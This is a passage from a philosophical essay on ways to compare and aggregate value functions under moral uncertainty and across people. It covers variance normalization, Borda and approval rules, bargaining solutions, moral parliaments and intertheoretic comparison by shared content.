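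It is less clear that equal variance lets Sophie lie to save her family. Suppose half of the options she might ever face involve lying. The standard deviation of the absolutist theory is then 0.5, so a lie loses two standard deviations, or 0.02 after multiplying by her 1 per cent credence in that theory. Saving her family of four gains 0.99 × 4/σ, where σ is the utilitarian theory's standard deviation, measured in lives. She may lie if σ is below 198. Few options anyone faces affect hundreds of lives, but the utilitarian extremes lie ten billion lives from the middle, and variance squares that distance. If even one option in about 2.6 quadrillion were at an extreme, σ would reach 198 and Sophie would have to tell the truth. Normalizing by mean absolute deviation from the median would allow up to about one extreme option in 50 million. Under equal range, a single extreme option would forbid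 the lie, however improbable that option is. Equal variance therefore improves on equal range here, but how much depends heavily on the probabilities one gives to remote options.

The same sensitivity affects theories without a best or worst option. MacAskill and colleagues count it as an advantage of variance that many unbounded theories have a finite variance, while none has a finite range. But the variance is finite only if extreme values become rare quickly enough. Suppose a theory gives options the values 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with probabilities 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on. The mean is 3, but the variance is infinite, because each value adds 3 to the mean of the squares. The two rival measures, the mean absolute difference and the mean absolute deviation from the median, are both finite here, so they do better on this count.

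### Influence as distance

The first derivation starts from a party that is indifferent between all the options and so has no influence on the choice. Multiplying any other party's function by 0.1, then 0.01 and so on shrinks that party's influence toward zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore measure a party's influence by how far its function is from the nearest flat function, one that gives every option the same value. They compare equalizing this distance to giving each party the same amount of credit to spend on moving away from indifference.

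With two options, A and B, each function is a point on a graph whose coordinates are the values it gives A and B. The flat functions form a diagonal line. A function that gives A the value 4 and B the value 1 is 3/√2, or about 2.12, away from that line, while one that gives A the value 3 and B the value 4 is about 0.71 away. Dividing each function by its distance from the line equalizes their influence.

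With n options, a function is a point in n-dimensional space, and the flat functions still form a line. The nearest flat function is the one whose constant value a makes the sum of (u(x) − a)² as small as possible, which happens when a is the mean of u. The distance is therefore

√[sum over x of (u(x) − mean u)²] = √n × the standard deviation of u.

Equal distance means equal standard deviation and so equal variance. Cotton-Barratt et al. and MacAskill et al. both write that the distance equals the standard deviation, leaving out the factor √n. The omission is harmless when every party faces the same list of options, because the factor is the same for all of them. It would matter if one averaged distances over lists of different lengths, since longer lists would count for more.

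Averaging also makes the choice between standard deviation and variance matter. Suppose one party's values have a standard deviation of 1 on each of two menus, and another's have a standard deviation of 2 on the first and 0 on the second. Their average standard deviations are both 1, but their average variances are 1 and 2, so someone using broad normalization has to choose which to average. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) faced this choice in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* because the software agents they trained on simulated moral dilemmas make a series of decisions. They average the variance over the situations that an agent can encounter, and then take the square root.

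### Which distance?

The derivation so far uses straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Other measures of distance lead to other rules. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the nearest flat function has the median as its constant value, and equal distance means equal mean absolute deviation from the median. If distance is the largest single difference, the nearest flat function lies halfway between the party's best and worst values, at a distance of half the range, so equal distance means equal range.

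The flat-sharing example shows how much depends on this.

| Distance | Dog owner | Other person | Ratio | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 2.00 | 12.00 | 6.0 | Mean absolute deviation from the median | A |
| Euclidean | 1.10 | 7.29 | 6.7 | Equal variance | A |
| Largest difference | 0.50 | 5.00 | 10.0 | Equal range | B |

These are three members of an infinite family, in which one raises the absolute differences to a power k of at least 1, adds them up and takes the kth root. The first row has k = 1, the second has k = 2, and the third is the limit as k grows. Moving from k = 2 to k = 3 raises the ratio to about 7.5, which is above the threshold of 7, so the pair should take flat B instead.

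The argument from distance excludes max-mean and mean-min because every distance in the family treats a function and its mirror image alike. But it does not exclude equal range, the rule that Sophie's case was meant to discredit. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that Euclidean distance is "not obviously correct". In his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), MacAskill had already found no decisive reason to prefer Euclidean distance to the sum of absolute differences.

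Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for the Euclidean version on the grounds that it alone treats all directions in the space equally. It is hard to see why this should matter for influence. Relabeling the options should not change the result of a fair rule, but every distance in the family meets that requirement. Treating all directions equally also means that rotating the space makes no difference, and a rotation can turn a preference about one option into a preference about several. The condition therefore assumes that those two preferences have the same influence, but the derivation was supposed to settle whether they do.

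Voting offers a better reason to use squares. In quadratic voting, casting v votes on an issue takes v² credits. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) describes a version that gives every voter the same budget to spread over several issues, so that personal wealth cannot buy influence. The squares of a voter's votes cannot add up to more than the budget, which puts the same limit on the Euclidean length of everyone's list of votes. Choosing a distance measure therefore amounts to choosing a rule for converting credits into votes. Ecoffet and Lehman define equal influence similarly. Each theory gets the same voting budget and the same conversion rule, and its votes are then multiplied by the credence in it.

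Suppose that each extra vote for an option raises its chance of winning by the same small amount, and lowers the chances of the others equally. If v(x) is the number of votes that a party casts for option x (negative for votes against), its expected gain is proportional to the sum of v(x) × (u(x) − mean u). The best way to spend a budget then depends on the price:

- If the cost is the square of the votes, the party should vote in proportion to u(x) − mean u.
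- If the cost is the number of votes, it should put everything on whichever option is furthest from its mean.
- If the only limit is a maximum vote per option, it should vote fully for everything above its mean and fully against everything below.

Only the square price leads the party to cast votes that match its own values, and those votes equal the values that equal variance assigns. Ecoffet and Lehman similarly prove that, under certain assumptions, a form of equal variance emerges from their voting system if the agent representing each theory chooses how to scale that theory's function instead of choosing each vote. They also saw the problem with the absolute-value price in practice. An agent could put its whole budget behind an option it only slightly preferred, and a good compromise then had no chance. They still used the absolute-value price for their main results with this system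 because training was less stable with the square price.

This argument seems stronger for people than for theories. People can misreport what they want, so a rule that rewards honesty is clearly useful. MacAskill and colleagues point out that theories are not agents and can't conceal their rankings. The argument also relies on an assumption about how votes affect the result. That assumption is not purely geometric, and it is close to the main assumption of the second derivation.

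### Influence as voting power

Voting theorists define a person's voting power as the chance that their vote will decide an election if all combinations of the others' votes are equally likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues adapt this idea to parties with unequal weights by considering the effect of a tiny increase in a party's weight.

Let S be the combined score that everyone else gives each option, and let w be the small weight added to a party with function u. The new score is (1 − w)·S + w·u. If B was ahead of A under S but the party prefers A, the added weight changes the winner from B to A only if B's lead was smaller than about w × (u(A) − u(B)). For example, if the party puts A 10 units above B and w is 0.001, B's lead must be less than about 0.01.

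If the distribution of possible leads is smooth, the chance of such a narrow lead is roughly proportional to its width, so the chance of reversing A and B is proportional to w × (u(A) − u(B)). The chance of a near-tie among three or more options is of order w², so it becomes negligible as w approaches zero. Summing over all pairs of options gives a total proportional to the mean absolute difference, so that is the statistic to equalize if influence means the probability of changing the decision.

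But some changes matter more than others. For a utilitarian theory, winning a decision about a pinprick is worth much less than winning one about a million deaths. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore multiply each chance by what the party gains, which is again u(A) − u(B). The expected gain from a pair is proportional to

w × (u(A) − u(B))².

Over a list of n options, the squared differences for all pairs add up to n² times the variance. In the flat-sharing example, the total is 6 for the dog owner (25 × 0.24) and 266 for the other person (25 × 10.64). Doubling a party's function doubles both the chance of changing the decision and the measured gain, so it quadruples the total. Dividing the other person's function by the square root of 266/6, or about 6.7, makes the two totals equal, and this number is the ratio of their standard deviations.

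MacAskill relied on this second argument to single out equal variance, since he thought the argument from distance left two candidates. MacAskill and colleagues also find it more compelling than the argument from distance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that equal variance is the only rule that both approaches support, and that it follows from the most natural version of each. The agreement between the approaches is weaker evidence for equal variance if the best reason for choosing Euclidean distance already assumes that small votes have proportional effects.

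### What the theorem assumes

The formal theorem uses two probability distributions. One covers the menus that might arise, and the other covers the normalized functions that might make up the rest of the decision-maker's credence. The theorem does not require particular distributions, but it places five conditions on them:

- Smoothness: the probabilities of different scores vary smoothly, with no lumps. If everyone else were certain to be indifferent, even the tiniest weight would decide everything.
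- Boundedness: the chance of changing the decision, per unit of added weight, has a limit on each menu, and these limits have a finite average over menus.
- Symmetry: relabelling the options on a menu does not change the probabilities of the combined scores.
- Full coverage: almost every combination of scores has some positive probability density.
- Independence: the probability that an option appears on a menu does not depend on which other options appear there.

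The first two conditions are technical, and full coverage is a fairly mild way to express ignorance. Independence is much less plausible, because options tend to come in sets. For example, Sophie can lie to the murderer only when she can also tell him the truth. The theorem gives weight to the difference between two options even if they could never appear together. The last step of the proof also treats the size of a menu as independent of its contents, which can be only approximately true.

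Symmetry has a similar effect, because it makes every option on a menu equally likely to be a serious contender, including options that almost any other theory would reject. In Sophie's case, the options that condemn billions of people to agony greatly increase the utilitarian theory's variance, though hardly any plausible rival would bring them close to winning. Under the theorem, preventing these outcomes counts as part of utilitarianism's influence, so the theory is scaled down accordingly. The usual measure of voting power is idealized in the same way, since it ignores what anyone knows about how people actually vote. That makes sense when designing a constitution for unknown voters, but it is less obviously right for someone who knows which theories they find credible.

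Saying that two parties have gained equally requires a common unit for measuring gains. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore add the assumption that whatever normalization one uses to make decisions, one must also use to measure what each party gains from them. They remark that this does not sound like a strong constraint, but without it the theorem would not yield equal variance.

Suppose someone accepts Hausman's view that the distance from worst to best represents the same amount of welfare for everyone, but wants each person to gain equally from having a vote. If they measure gains as shares of a person's range, then by the same calculation they should multiply each function by its range divided by its variance. In the flat-sharing example, one of the dog owner's units then counts for about 4.4 of the other person's, instead of 6.7 under equal variance. Or suppose two people's preferences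 have the same shape, but one of them has ten times as much welfare at stake. Equalizing their expected welfare gains would require dividing that person's welfare by 100, which would leave them with a tenth of the other's influence, and few people would call that an equal say.

The consistency requirement makes most sense if there is no fact about how the parties compare, because then no other unit is available. It is also acceptable if equal variance gives the true comparison. It is hard to justify for someone who believes a different comparison is true and wants to scale down strong preferences only for fairness.

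### Tiny weights and large ones

The argument from distance applies to people just as it does to theories, because it depends only on the welfare or value functions. The argument from voting power depends on how much weight each party has, which differs between the two problems.

One voter among millions has about as little weight as the theorem requires, and the other voters' preferences add up to something fairly smooth, but a moral theory may have a credence of one half. MacAskill first said that a theory's expected benefit from being included in the decision, instead of ignored, should be proportional to its credence. The later theorem covers only the benefit from the first small increment of credence. MacAskill and colleagues note that a theory's preferred option might already be chosen every time at a credence slightly below 1, in which case the theory would gain nothing from further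 increases. This can happen at much lower credences. If a menu contains two options and one normalizes narrowly, a theory with 60 per cent credence wins whenever it has a preference, so raising its credence to 70 per cent changes nothing.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also handle unequal credences by dividing credence into equal, ever smaller blocks. But all the blocks assigned to the same theory vote together, so we can't infer their combined effect from the effect of the first.

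A small example illustrates the error. Suppose the two sets of values from the flat-sharing example belong to two theories, each with credence one half, and every way of matching the first theory's values to the second's is equally likely. Under equal variance, including the first theory instead of ignoring it gains an average of 1.02 standard deviations by that theory's values, and including the second gains 0.89 by its own. The theorem's exact equality no longer holds, but the gains are still fairly close. Under equal range they are further apart, at 1.22 and 0.67. This is only one pair of functions, but it suggests that equal variance can remain a reasonable approximation when weights are large, even though the proof no longer applies.

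Even among people, a large population does not guarantee that each person's effect is small. *Nash Equilbria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) studies voters who buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number they buy. In a large electorate, most people buy votes roughly in proportion to how much they care about the result, as one would expect if a single vote barely changes the total. But this approximation can fail badly for voters with the most extreme preferences.

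Equal variance does not let anyone gain extra votes, but a person with a very narrow concern can still have a large effect. Suppose someone favours one of a million options and is indifferent between the rest. Their standard deviation is about 0.001 of the distance from worst to best, so normalizing it to 1 puts the favoured option 1,000 units above the others. If a million other people have independent preferences, each with a standard deviation of 1, their combined scores for two given options typically differ by about 1,400 units. In a choice between the favoured option and one other, this person would reverse the others' collective decision about a quarter of the time.

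## Methods that need no common unit: rankings, favourites and bargains

Equal range and equal variance both construct a common unit from the shape of each party's function. Some economists and philosophers think no common unit exists and that we have to manage without one.

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show that one person gets more satisfaction than another from the same income. He told of an Indian official who tried to explain Bentham's utilitarianism to a Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins rejected this answer but saw no way to refute it by evidence. He concluded that economists should treat any weighing of one person's gain against another's as an ethical judgment. His own judgment was that governments should usually act as if people were equal. Arrow went further and held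 that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning. He therefore asked what a society could do with rankings alone, which led to his impossibility theorem.

Sceptics about comparing value across moral theories have a different reason. Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that moral theories typically don't include a comparison of their values with those of other theories, so having some credence in two of them doesn't commit anyone to an exchange rate. He cites John Broome's example of average and total utilitarianism. Giving eight billion people one more unit of wellbeing each raises the average by 1 and the total by 8 billion. If the two units counted equally, average utilitarianism would hardly ever affect a decision, and any other rate seems arbitrary. Nissan-Rozen (2015) also denies in *Against Moral Hedging* that such comparisons are meaningful.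 James Hudson had concluded in 1989 that a morally uncertain person can't hedge between theories. Robbins's problem was that we can't observe other minds, so there could still be a fact about how their welfare compares. Nothing about the two utilitarian theories is hidden, yet there still seems to be no rate between them. Someone could therefore accept one kind of scepticism and reject the other.

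### Following a favourite

In 1996 Edward Gracely recommended acting on whichever theory is most likely to be right. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended this rule, known as My Favourite Theory, in 2014. The usual objection is that it ignores stakes, as in the earlier case of someone with 51 per cent credence in one theory and 49 per cent in another. But as Gustafsson replies, saying one theory has more at stake means comparing gaps on two different scales. Anyone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless can't raise the objection.

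Arrow's theorem makes the rule hard to avoid for anyone who accepts his other conditions. With fixed credences and at least three options, any method that meets those conditions and uses only the theories' rankings must rank one option above another whenever one particular theory does. A person with that power would be a dictator, but following one theory doesn't wrong the others, so the usual reason for excluding dictators doesn't carry over.

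A more awkward problem is how to count theories. Suppose Sophie has 40 per cent credence in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten and 60 per cent in utilitarianism. She then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gives each 30 per cent. Her favourite theory is now the one that forbids the killing, though her view of this choice hasn't changed. To solve this, Gustafsson and Torpman count two theories as one only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ.

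MacAskill and colleagues respond with an example in which someone has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. The 98 versions agree about the present decision but differ in some rare cases, so they count as separate theories. My Favourite Theory then requires following utilitarianism, which this person is 98 per cent sure is false. Gustafsson answers that the objection must assume either that one should do whatever is most likely to be right or that the 98 versions belong together. The first assumption is a rule that leads to cyclical choices. The second implies a better way of counting theories, which My Favourite Theory can adopt, though this reply is incomplete without an account of what makes theories belong together. Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory because it can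 require a series of choices that is worse in expectation according to every theory, a problem he thinks also defeats every other method that avoids comparisons.

Doing whatever is most likely to be permissible, a rule called My Favourite Option, avoids the counting problem. MacAskill and colleagues reject both rules because of cases like the following. A judge is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if he is acquitted today. A retrial would lead to a later acquittal with a much smaller risk of riots. The judge has credence in three theories that only rank the options:

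| Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 per cent | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| 34 per cent | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| 31 per cent | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Under both rules, the judge should convict. Yet a retrial is almost as likely as conviction to be the best option and is certain to be at least second best, while conviction is 65 per cent likely to be the worst. This objection works even if theories are incomparable, because it uses only credences and rankings.

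### Borda and its rivals

The credence-weighted Borda rule uses the whole ranking. Retrial scores 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60. Another method compares the options in pairs and counts the credence on each side. Retrial also wins this way, by 65 to 35 against conviction and by 69 to 31 against acquittal. An option that beats every other option in pairwise comparisons is a Condorcet winner, and many voting theorists favour methods that choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

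MacAskill and colleagues think these methods respond badly to changes in credence. Their example has four options and five theories:

| Theory | Credence, in sixteenths | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | 3 | D, A, B, C |
| 3 | 3 | D, A, C, B |
| 4 | 4 | B, C, D, A |
| 5 | 1 | C, D, B, A |

Every option loses to some other, so there is no Condorcet winner. The Simpson–Kramer method then chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. This is D, whose worst defeat is to C, by 10 to 6. Suppose new arguments raise the fifth theory's share from 1 part to 5 and the other shares stay the same, making 20 parts in total. D now loses to C by 14 to 6, while B's worst defeat is only 11 to 9, so the method chooses B. The fifth theory ranks D above B, so evidence in its favour has made the decision worse by its own standard. Hervé Moulin proved that every method that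 always elects a Condorcet winner is open to this problem. Under Borda, the same change moves the choice from A, the fifth theory's worst option, to D, its second best.

Borda avoids the problem because it gives a fixed number of points for each rank. Other scoring rules do this too, but Peyton Young proved that only Borda also satisfies Cancellation. Cancellation requires all the options to tie if, in every pair, each option is equally likely to be the better one.

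MacAskill and colleagues don't use Borda for theories with measurable gaps between options, because Borda ignores the size of those gaps. If one theory gives three options the values 10, 9 and 0, and another gives them 0, 90 and 100, Borda produces a three-way tie at equal credences. The second option is nearly the best on both theories, and equal range gives it a total of 1.8, against 1.0 for each of the others.

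### Does Borda bring back cardinal values?

Tarsney (2017) objects in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that using the Borda rule means not taking merely ordinal theories seriously. He thinks its scores are arbitrary unless the rankings reflect underlying cardinal values.

Cancellation shows why this is a problem. Suppose someone is equally confident in a theory that ranks A above B above C and in one that reverses the order. B is certain to be second best, and A is equally likely to be best or worst. Cancellation requires a tie, which makes sense if second place is halfway between first and last. MacAskill and colleagues consider the view that B is better because it is safer. They reply that if people should be neutral about risk when values are measurable, they should be neutral here too. But neutrality about risk is an attitude to amounts, and a bare ranking contains none, so the reply seems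 to assume what Tarsney says Borda needs.

Hausman had already rejected comparing people's welfare by counting the options below each person's position, because the count depends on how finely one divides the options. Tarsney raises the same problem as his second objection to Borda. His first is that a theory that only ranks options has no distances between them to measure. He is right to separate the two, because each can apply without the other. If the law fixes a list of five candidates for a post, nobody can split or add options, so Hausman's objection disappears, but there is still no reason to treat the step from first to second as equal to the step from fourth to fifth. If a theory does have measurable gaps but we know only its ranking, Tarsney's first objection disappears, but the number of listed options between A and B is still poor evidence of how far apart they are.

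A voter may have strong and weak preferences that the ballot doesn't record, so Borda's equal gaps between ranks can serve as an estimate of them. If someone's values for five options are independent draws from a uniform distribution, the gaps between them are equal on average. If the draws come from a normal distribution, the average gap is about 0.67 of a standard deviation between first and second, but only 0.50 between second and third. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, suggests that moral theories may be intrinsically ordinal, which would make psychological strength of preference irrelevant. If so, theories have no hidden strengths to estimate, and the best defence of Borda for voters doesn't carry over to them.

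Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, defends equal gaps even for theories that only rank options. He argues that equal gaps are the most neutral guess and that an ordinal theory gives no grounds for preferring any others. That is a good reason to choose equal gaps over unequal ones if we must assign gaps at all, but Tarsney asks why we should assign them.

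His own alternative, proposed in 2019, is the McKelvey uncovered set. Option A covers option B if A beats B in a pairwise contest, A beats everything B beats, and everything that beats A also beats B. An option is permissible if nothing covers it. In the judge's case, only the retrial is uncovered. Another point in the method's favour is that any option it chooses from each of two menus is also chosen when the menus are combined. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) lists the uncovered set among the methods with this property.

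Tarsney also thinks that the uncovered set mostly escapes MacAskill's objection about changing credences. It does well in the five-theory example, where it permits A, B and D at first, and A, C and D after the fifth theory gains credence. The fifth theory's favourite option, C, has replaced its third choice, B. But the method permits three of the four options both times, so it gives little guidance.

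It has a worse problem when there are only two theories. The one with more credence wins every contest on which they disagree, so the method amounts to following the favourite theory, which it was meant to improve on. Suppose the two parties in the flat-sharing example are theories, and the promise-keeping theory has 51 per cent credence. B is then the only permissible flat, whereas Borda still selects A until that credence reaches about 55 per cent.

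### Approval and fixed sums

Some theories don't rank all the options. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney suggests that a moral theory may need only to sort options into permissible and impermissible, though it may also rank them, give them measurable values or include several dimensions of value. He considers adding structure to the simpler theories, removing it from the richer ones, and combining similar theories first and then combining the results. He tentatively prefers the last.

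Incomparable options cause particular trouble for the Borda rule. Suppose a theory ranks A above B and leaves C incomparable to both. If an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, A scores 1, C scores 0 and B scores −1. These scores place C between A and B, although the theory does not rank it there. In 2024 Lee Elkin argued that an extended Borda rule for incomplete rankings fails, and proposed approval voting instead. In approval voting, each voter may approve any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. When moral theories take the place of voters, an option's score can be the total credence in the theories that approve it.

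This method requires a line between approval and disapproval instead of a common unit. Newberry and Ord (2021) point out in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that if a theory approves exactly what it permits, the method is the same as My Favourite Option. The judge would then have to convict if each theory permits only its top option. If every theory's second choice also counts as approved, the retrial gets 100 per cent approval, but a theory that only ranks options doesn't determine where to draw the line.

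Leicht proposes giving every theory the same total amount of choiceworthiness to distribute over the options. The model is cumulative voting, in which each voter has a fixed number of votes to spread over the candidates. If a theory gives an option the value c(x), and the fixed total is s, the option's new value is

s × c(x) / (sum of c over all the options).

With s = 100, flat A scores 0 + 43.5 = 43.5 before weighting by credence, and B scores 50 + 13.0 = 63.0. When a theory's worst option has the value 0, as here, this method is the mean-min rule. Leicht also allows the lowest value to be above 0, to reflect differences in stakes. In his example, one world contains a trillion people at wellbeing 100, and another contains a hundred people at 101. The normalized values are about 100 and 0 under total utilitarianism, but 49.75 and 50.25 under average utilitarianism. The larger world scores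 higher unless credence in total utilitarianism is below about 0.5 per cent.

But this result depends on where the average view's scale starts. If we counted wellbeing from 100 instead of 0, the view's values for the two worlds would be 0 and 1, which normalize to 0 and 100. The two theories would then have equal stakes. Fixed-sum voting therefore needs a meaningful zero point for each theory. Leicht thinks most numerical theories have one, and he allows any suitable scale for the others. For those theories, the choice of zero point determines how much influence they get.

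### Bargains between people

Bargaining theory asks what the parties could agree on. John Nash's 1950 solution uses each person's utility function and a disagreement point, which is what each person gets if they reach no agreement. For two people with disagreement utilities d₁ and d₂, it selects the agreement, possibly a lottery, that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

provided that neither does worse than without a deal. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same. Adding a constant to someone's utilities raises u and d equally and has no effect.

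Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another solution in 1975. Each person's maximum gain is the most they could gain from any agreement that leaves the other at least as well off as having no agreement. The solution is the best agreement that gives both people the same fraction of their maximum gain. This also works in any units.

In the flat-sharing example, the two people can agree on a lottery between A and B. If B has probability p, the dog owner's utility is p and the other person's is 10 − 7p. The result depends on what happens if they don't agree:

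| Without an agreement | Disagreement point | Chance of B, Nash | Chance of B, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is as badly off as in their worst flat | 0, 0 | 71 per cent | 59 per cent |
| They rent flat D | 0, 5 | 36 per cent | 36 per cent |

In the first row, Kalai–Smorodinsky uses the same scale as the zero-one rule, but makes the two people's shares equal instead of maximizing their sum. In the second row, the other person has a better fallback, which halves the dog owner's chance of living with a dog under the Nash solution. Sen objected in 1970 that such an advantage may predict a bargain without making it fair. For example, unemployed workers may accept terrible wages because their alternative is worse.

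Moral theories don't have a fallback in this sense, because they aren't parties that can refuse a deal, and the person deciding will do something in any case. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have applied the Nash solution to theories, with credences as bargaining weights, but anyone using this method must still stipulate a disagreement point.

### A parliament of theories

Newberry and Ord develop Nick Bostrom's 2006 proposal for an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates can negotiate, suggest new options and trade votes. Each delegate then votes for one option, and under proportional-chances voting, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Splitting a theory into near-identical versions changes nothing if their delegates vote alike. Even a small group has some influence, so the majority has a reason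 to bargain with it.

The voting rule also supplies a disagreement point. If there are no deals, each theory's favourite option has a chance of winning equal to the credence in that theory. If the two theories in the flat-sharing example each have half the credence, A and B are equally likely without a deal. This coin toss is worth 0.5 on the promise-keeping theory's scale and 6.5 on the other's. A further option, F, has a 60 per cent chance of keeping the promise and does 6.8 units of good. F is better than the coin toss on both scales, so both sets of delegates have reason to vote for it. Equal range instead selects B, which scores 1.30 to F's 1.28.

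Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament is better at finding compromises than maximizing expected choiceworthiness is, and this example supports their claim. They also suggest that some parliaments could choose compromises that no exchange rate would justify. Their preferred voting rule doesn't seem to allow this in a single decision involving two theories, at least if the delegates care only about expected value. If an option is worse on both theories' scales than some lottery between A and B, at least one side does better with no deal.

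A lottery could also pick an option with hardly any support. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes then wins. They note that real members of parliament would soon notice the deception. The solution works only because the delegates are imaginary, so it can't carry over to people.

In their main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty delegates care only about human welfare, which here means her enjoyment, and she would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Thirty also care about vertebrates, and they favour the linguine. Ten care about all animals and favour the curry. The remaining twenty object only to pork. My Favourite Theory selects the pie, and My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which is 50 per cent likely to be permissible. Newberry and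 Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

It is hard to see how the delegates would reach that result if dinner were the only item on the agenda. The forty human-welfare delegates rank the curry last, so voting for it would gain them nothing. They have more reason to offer to give up the pie if the other delegates agree on the linguine. The curry becomes a likely choice if they can trade their votes on dinner for votes on something they consider more important, so the choice of dinner depends on what else the parliament is deciding. Such trades require comparing the stakes of different decisions within each theory, but they don't require an exchange rate between theories.

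## The case for comparing by content, not by statistics

Griffin objects to equal range because some people's peaks of welfare are higher than others'. The same objection applies to equal variance and every other statistical rule. It also has a counterpart for moral theories. If more is at stake according to one theory than according to another, giving both the same spread erases that difference. Critics who raise this objection want to compare people or theories by what they value or what they are like.

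Two people may each place an option halfway up a scale from 0 to 1, even though one cares ten times as much as the other about everything on it. Rossi (2006) points out in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons* that their choices would look the same either way. He borrows an example from Richard Jeffrey in which Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive, while his sister Eve mildly prefers tomato soup. The children agree to have the chowder. Yet if these are the only two options, the soups tie under every statistical rule. Broad normalization would favour Adam only if the difference between the soups took up more of his scale than of Eve's.

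The objection applies to using a statistic to find out how the parties really compare, not to using it only for fairness.

### Theories with something in common

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, proposes comparing theories through whatever they share. His example is Clara, who is sure that pleasure has value and unsure whether beauty does. She has credence p in a theory on which only pleasure counts, and credence 1 − p in a pluralist theory on which beauty counts too. The pluralist theory includes an exchange rate between the two goods. Call a unit of pleasure a hedon, and call the amount of beauty that the pluralist theory values equally an aestheton. If a hedon is worth the same on both theories, the expected value of an option O is

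EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O).

Pleasure counts in full because Clara has no doubts about it. Beauty is discounted by the chance that it is worthless.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, works through a similar case with numbers. Inti would like to eat a fish for lunch. She is torn between the view that animal suffering is negligible next to human concerns and the view that it matters just as much as human suffering. She gives a morally neutral act the value 0 and rates her options as follows:

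| | Animals negligible | Animals matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the fish | 1 | −6 |
| Avoid it | −1 | −1 |

Going without a meal she craves is equally bad on both views, so avoiding the fish scores −1 on both. The drop of 7 in the top row represents the fish's suffering. If her credence in equal weight for animals is q, eating has an expected value of 1 − 7q and avoiding has −1. She should therefore avoid the fish if q is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. At equal credences, eating has an expected value of −2.5.

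Narrow normalization leads to a different conclusion. The gap between the options is 2 on one view and 5 on the other, but every statistical rule makes these gaps equal, so Inti may eat the fish as long as q is below 50 per cent. If she is 40 per cent confident that animals matter equally, she should eat it according to these rules, but not if the views are compared using the shared unit.

Broad normalization distorts the comparison in another way. Suppose that, over all the options Inti might face, effects on humans have a standard deviation of 3 on both views. On the view that animals matter equally, effects on animals add an unrelated component with a standard deviation of 4, so that view's total standard deviation is 5. Equalizing the variances then makes the same benefit to a human worth only three fifths as much on that view as on the other, though the two views agree about humans.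 If Inti has equal credence in both views, a benefit to animals must be about 2.7 times as large as a rival benefit to humans to have the same expected value, whereas with the shared unit it must be twice as large.

The method requires the theories to agree on how valuable something is, not just that it is valuable. Tarsney imagines someone who would accept the pleasure-only theory if morality were objective, and the pluralist theory if morality were only a matter of what people care about. That person has no obvious reason to think a hedon is worth the same in both cases. And if two theories share several values but weigh them differently, someone has to decide which value to hold fixed.

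James Hudson's argument against hedging imagines someone with 60 per cent credence that only pleasure is good and 40 per cent that only self-realization is. One act produces ten units of pleasure and two of self-realization, and another produces nine and thirty. This person is certain that one of the two goods is worthless, so Hudson concludes that there is no common measure. Tarsney answers that a third theory, on which both are good, can supply an exchange rate between them if the person has some credence in it. With a very small credence in that theory, the second act is better as long as a unit of self-realization is worth more than about 0.05 units of pleasure on that theory. The solution is neat, but it makes the comparison depend heavily on a theory the person is almost certain is false, since going from no credence in it to one in a million would turn an impossible comparison into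 an exact one.

Theories can also share a rule for handling risk. In Tarsney's example, David believes that an absolute prohibition applies to an act whenever the act is more likely than not to violate it. He can stop Thomas from killing ten people only by killing him. Suppose David is 70 per cent sure that Thomas is an innocent threat and 60 per cent sure that killing innocent threats is forbidden. If the two questions are independent, the chance that killing Thomas would violate the prohibition is 42 per cent, so David may kill him. The rule lets David combine moral and factual uncertainty without using any unit of value.

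Often the shared content only narrows the range of possible comparisons. Simone is unsure whether to accept utilitarianism or a view that gives people below some threshold of wellbeing twice the weight of everyone else. Whether that view raises the weight of the worse off or lowers the weight of the better off depends on the reasons behind it. The worse off count for more than they do under utilitarianism if deprivation is an extra evil, while the better off count for less if people who have enough can no longer demand as much concern from others. If the view comes with no explanation, Tarsney suggests that its weight for the worse off is between one and two times the utilitarian weight. If Simone has equal credence in the two views, this range leaves her without an answer only when a benefit to the better off is between 1.33 and 1.5 times as large as the rival benefit to the worse off.

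### Where the shared unit comes from

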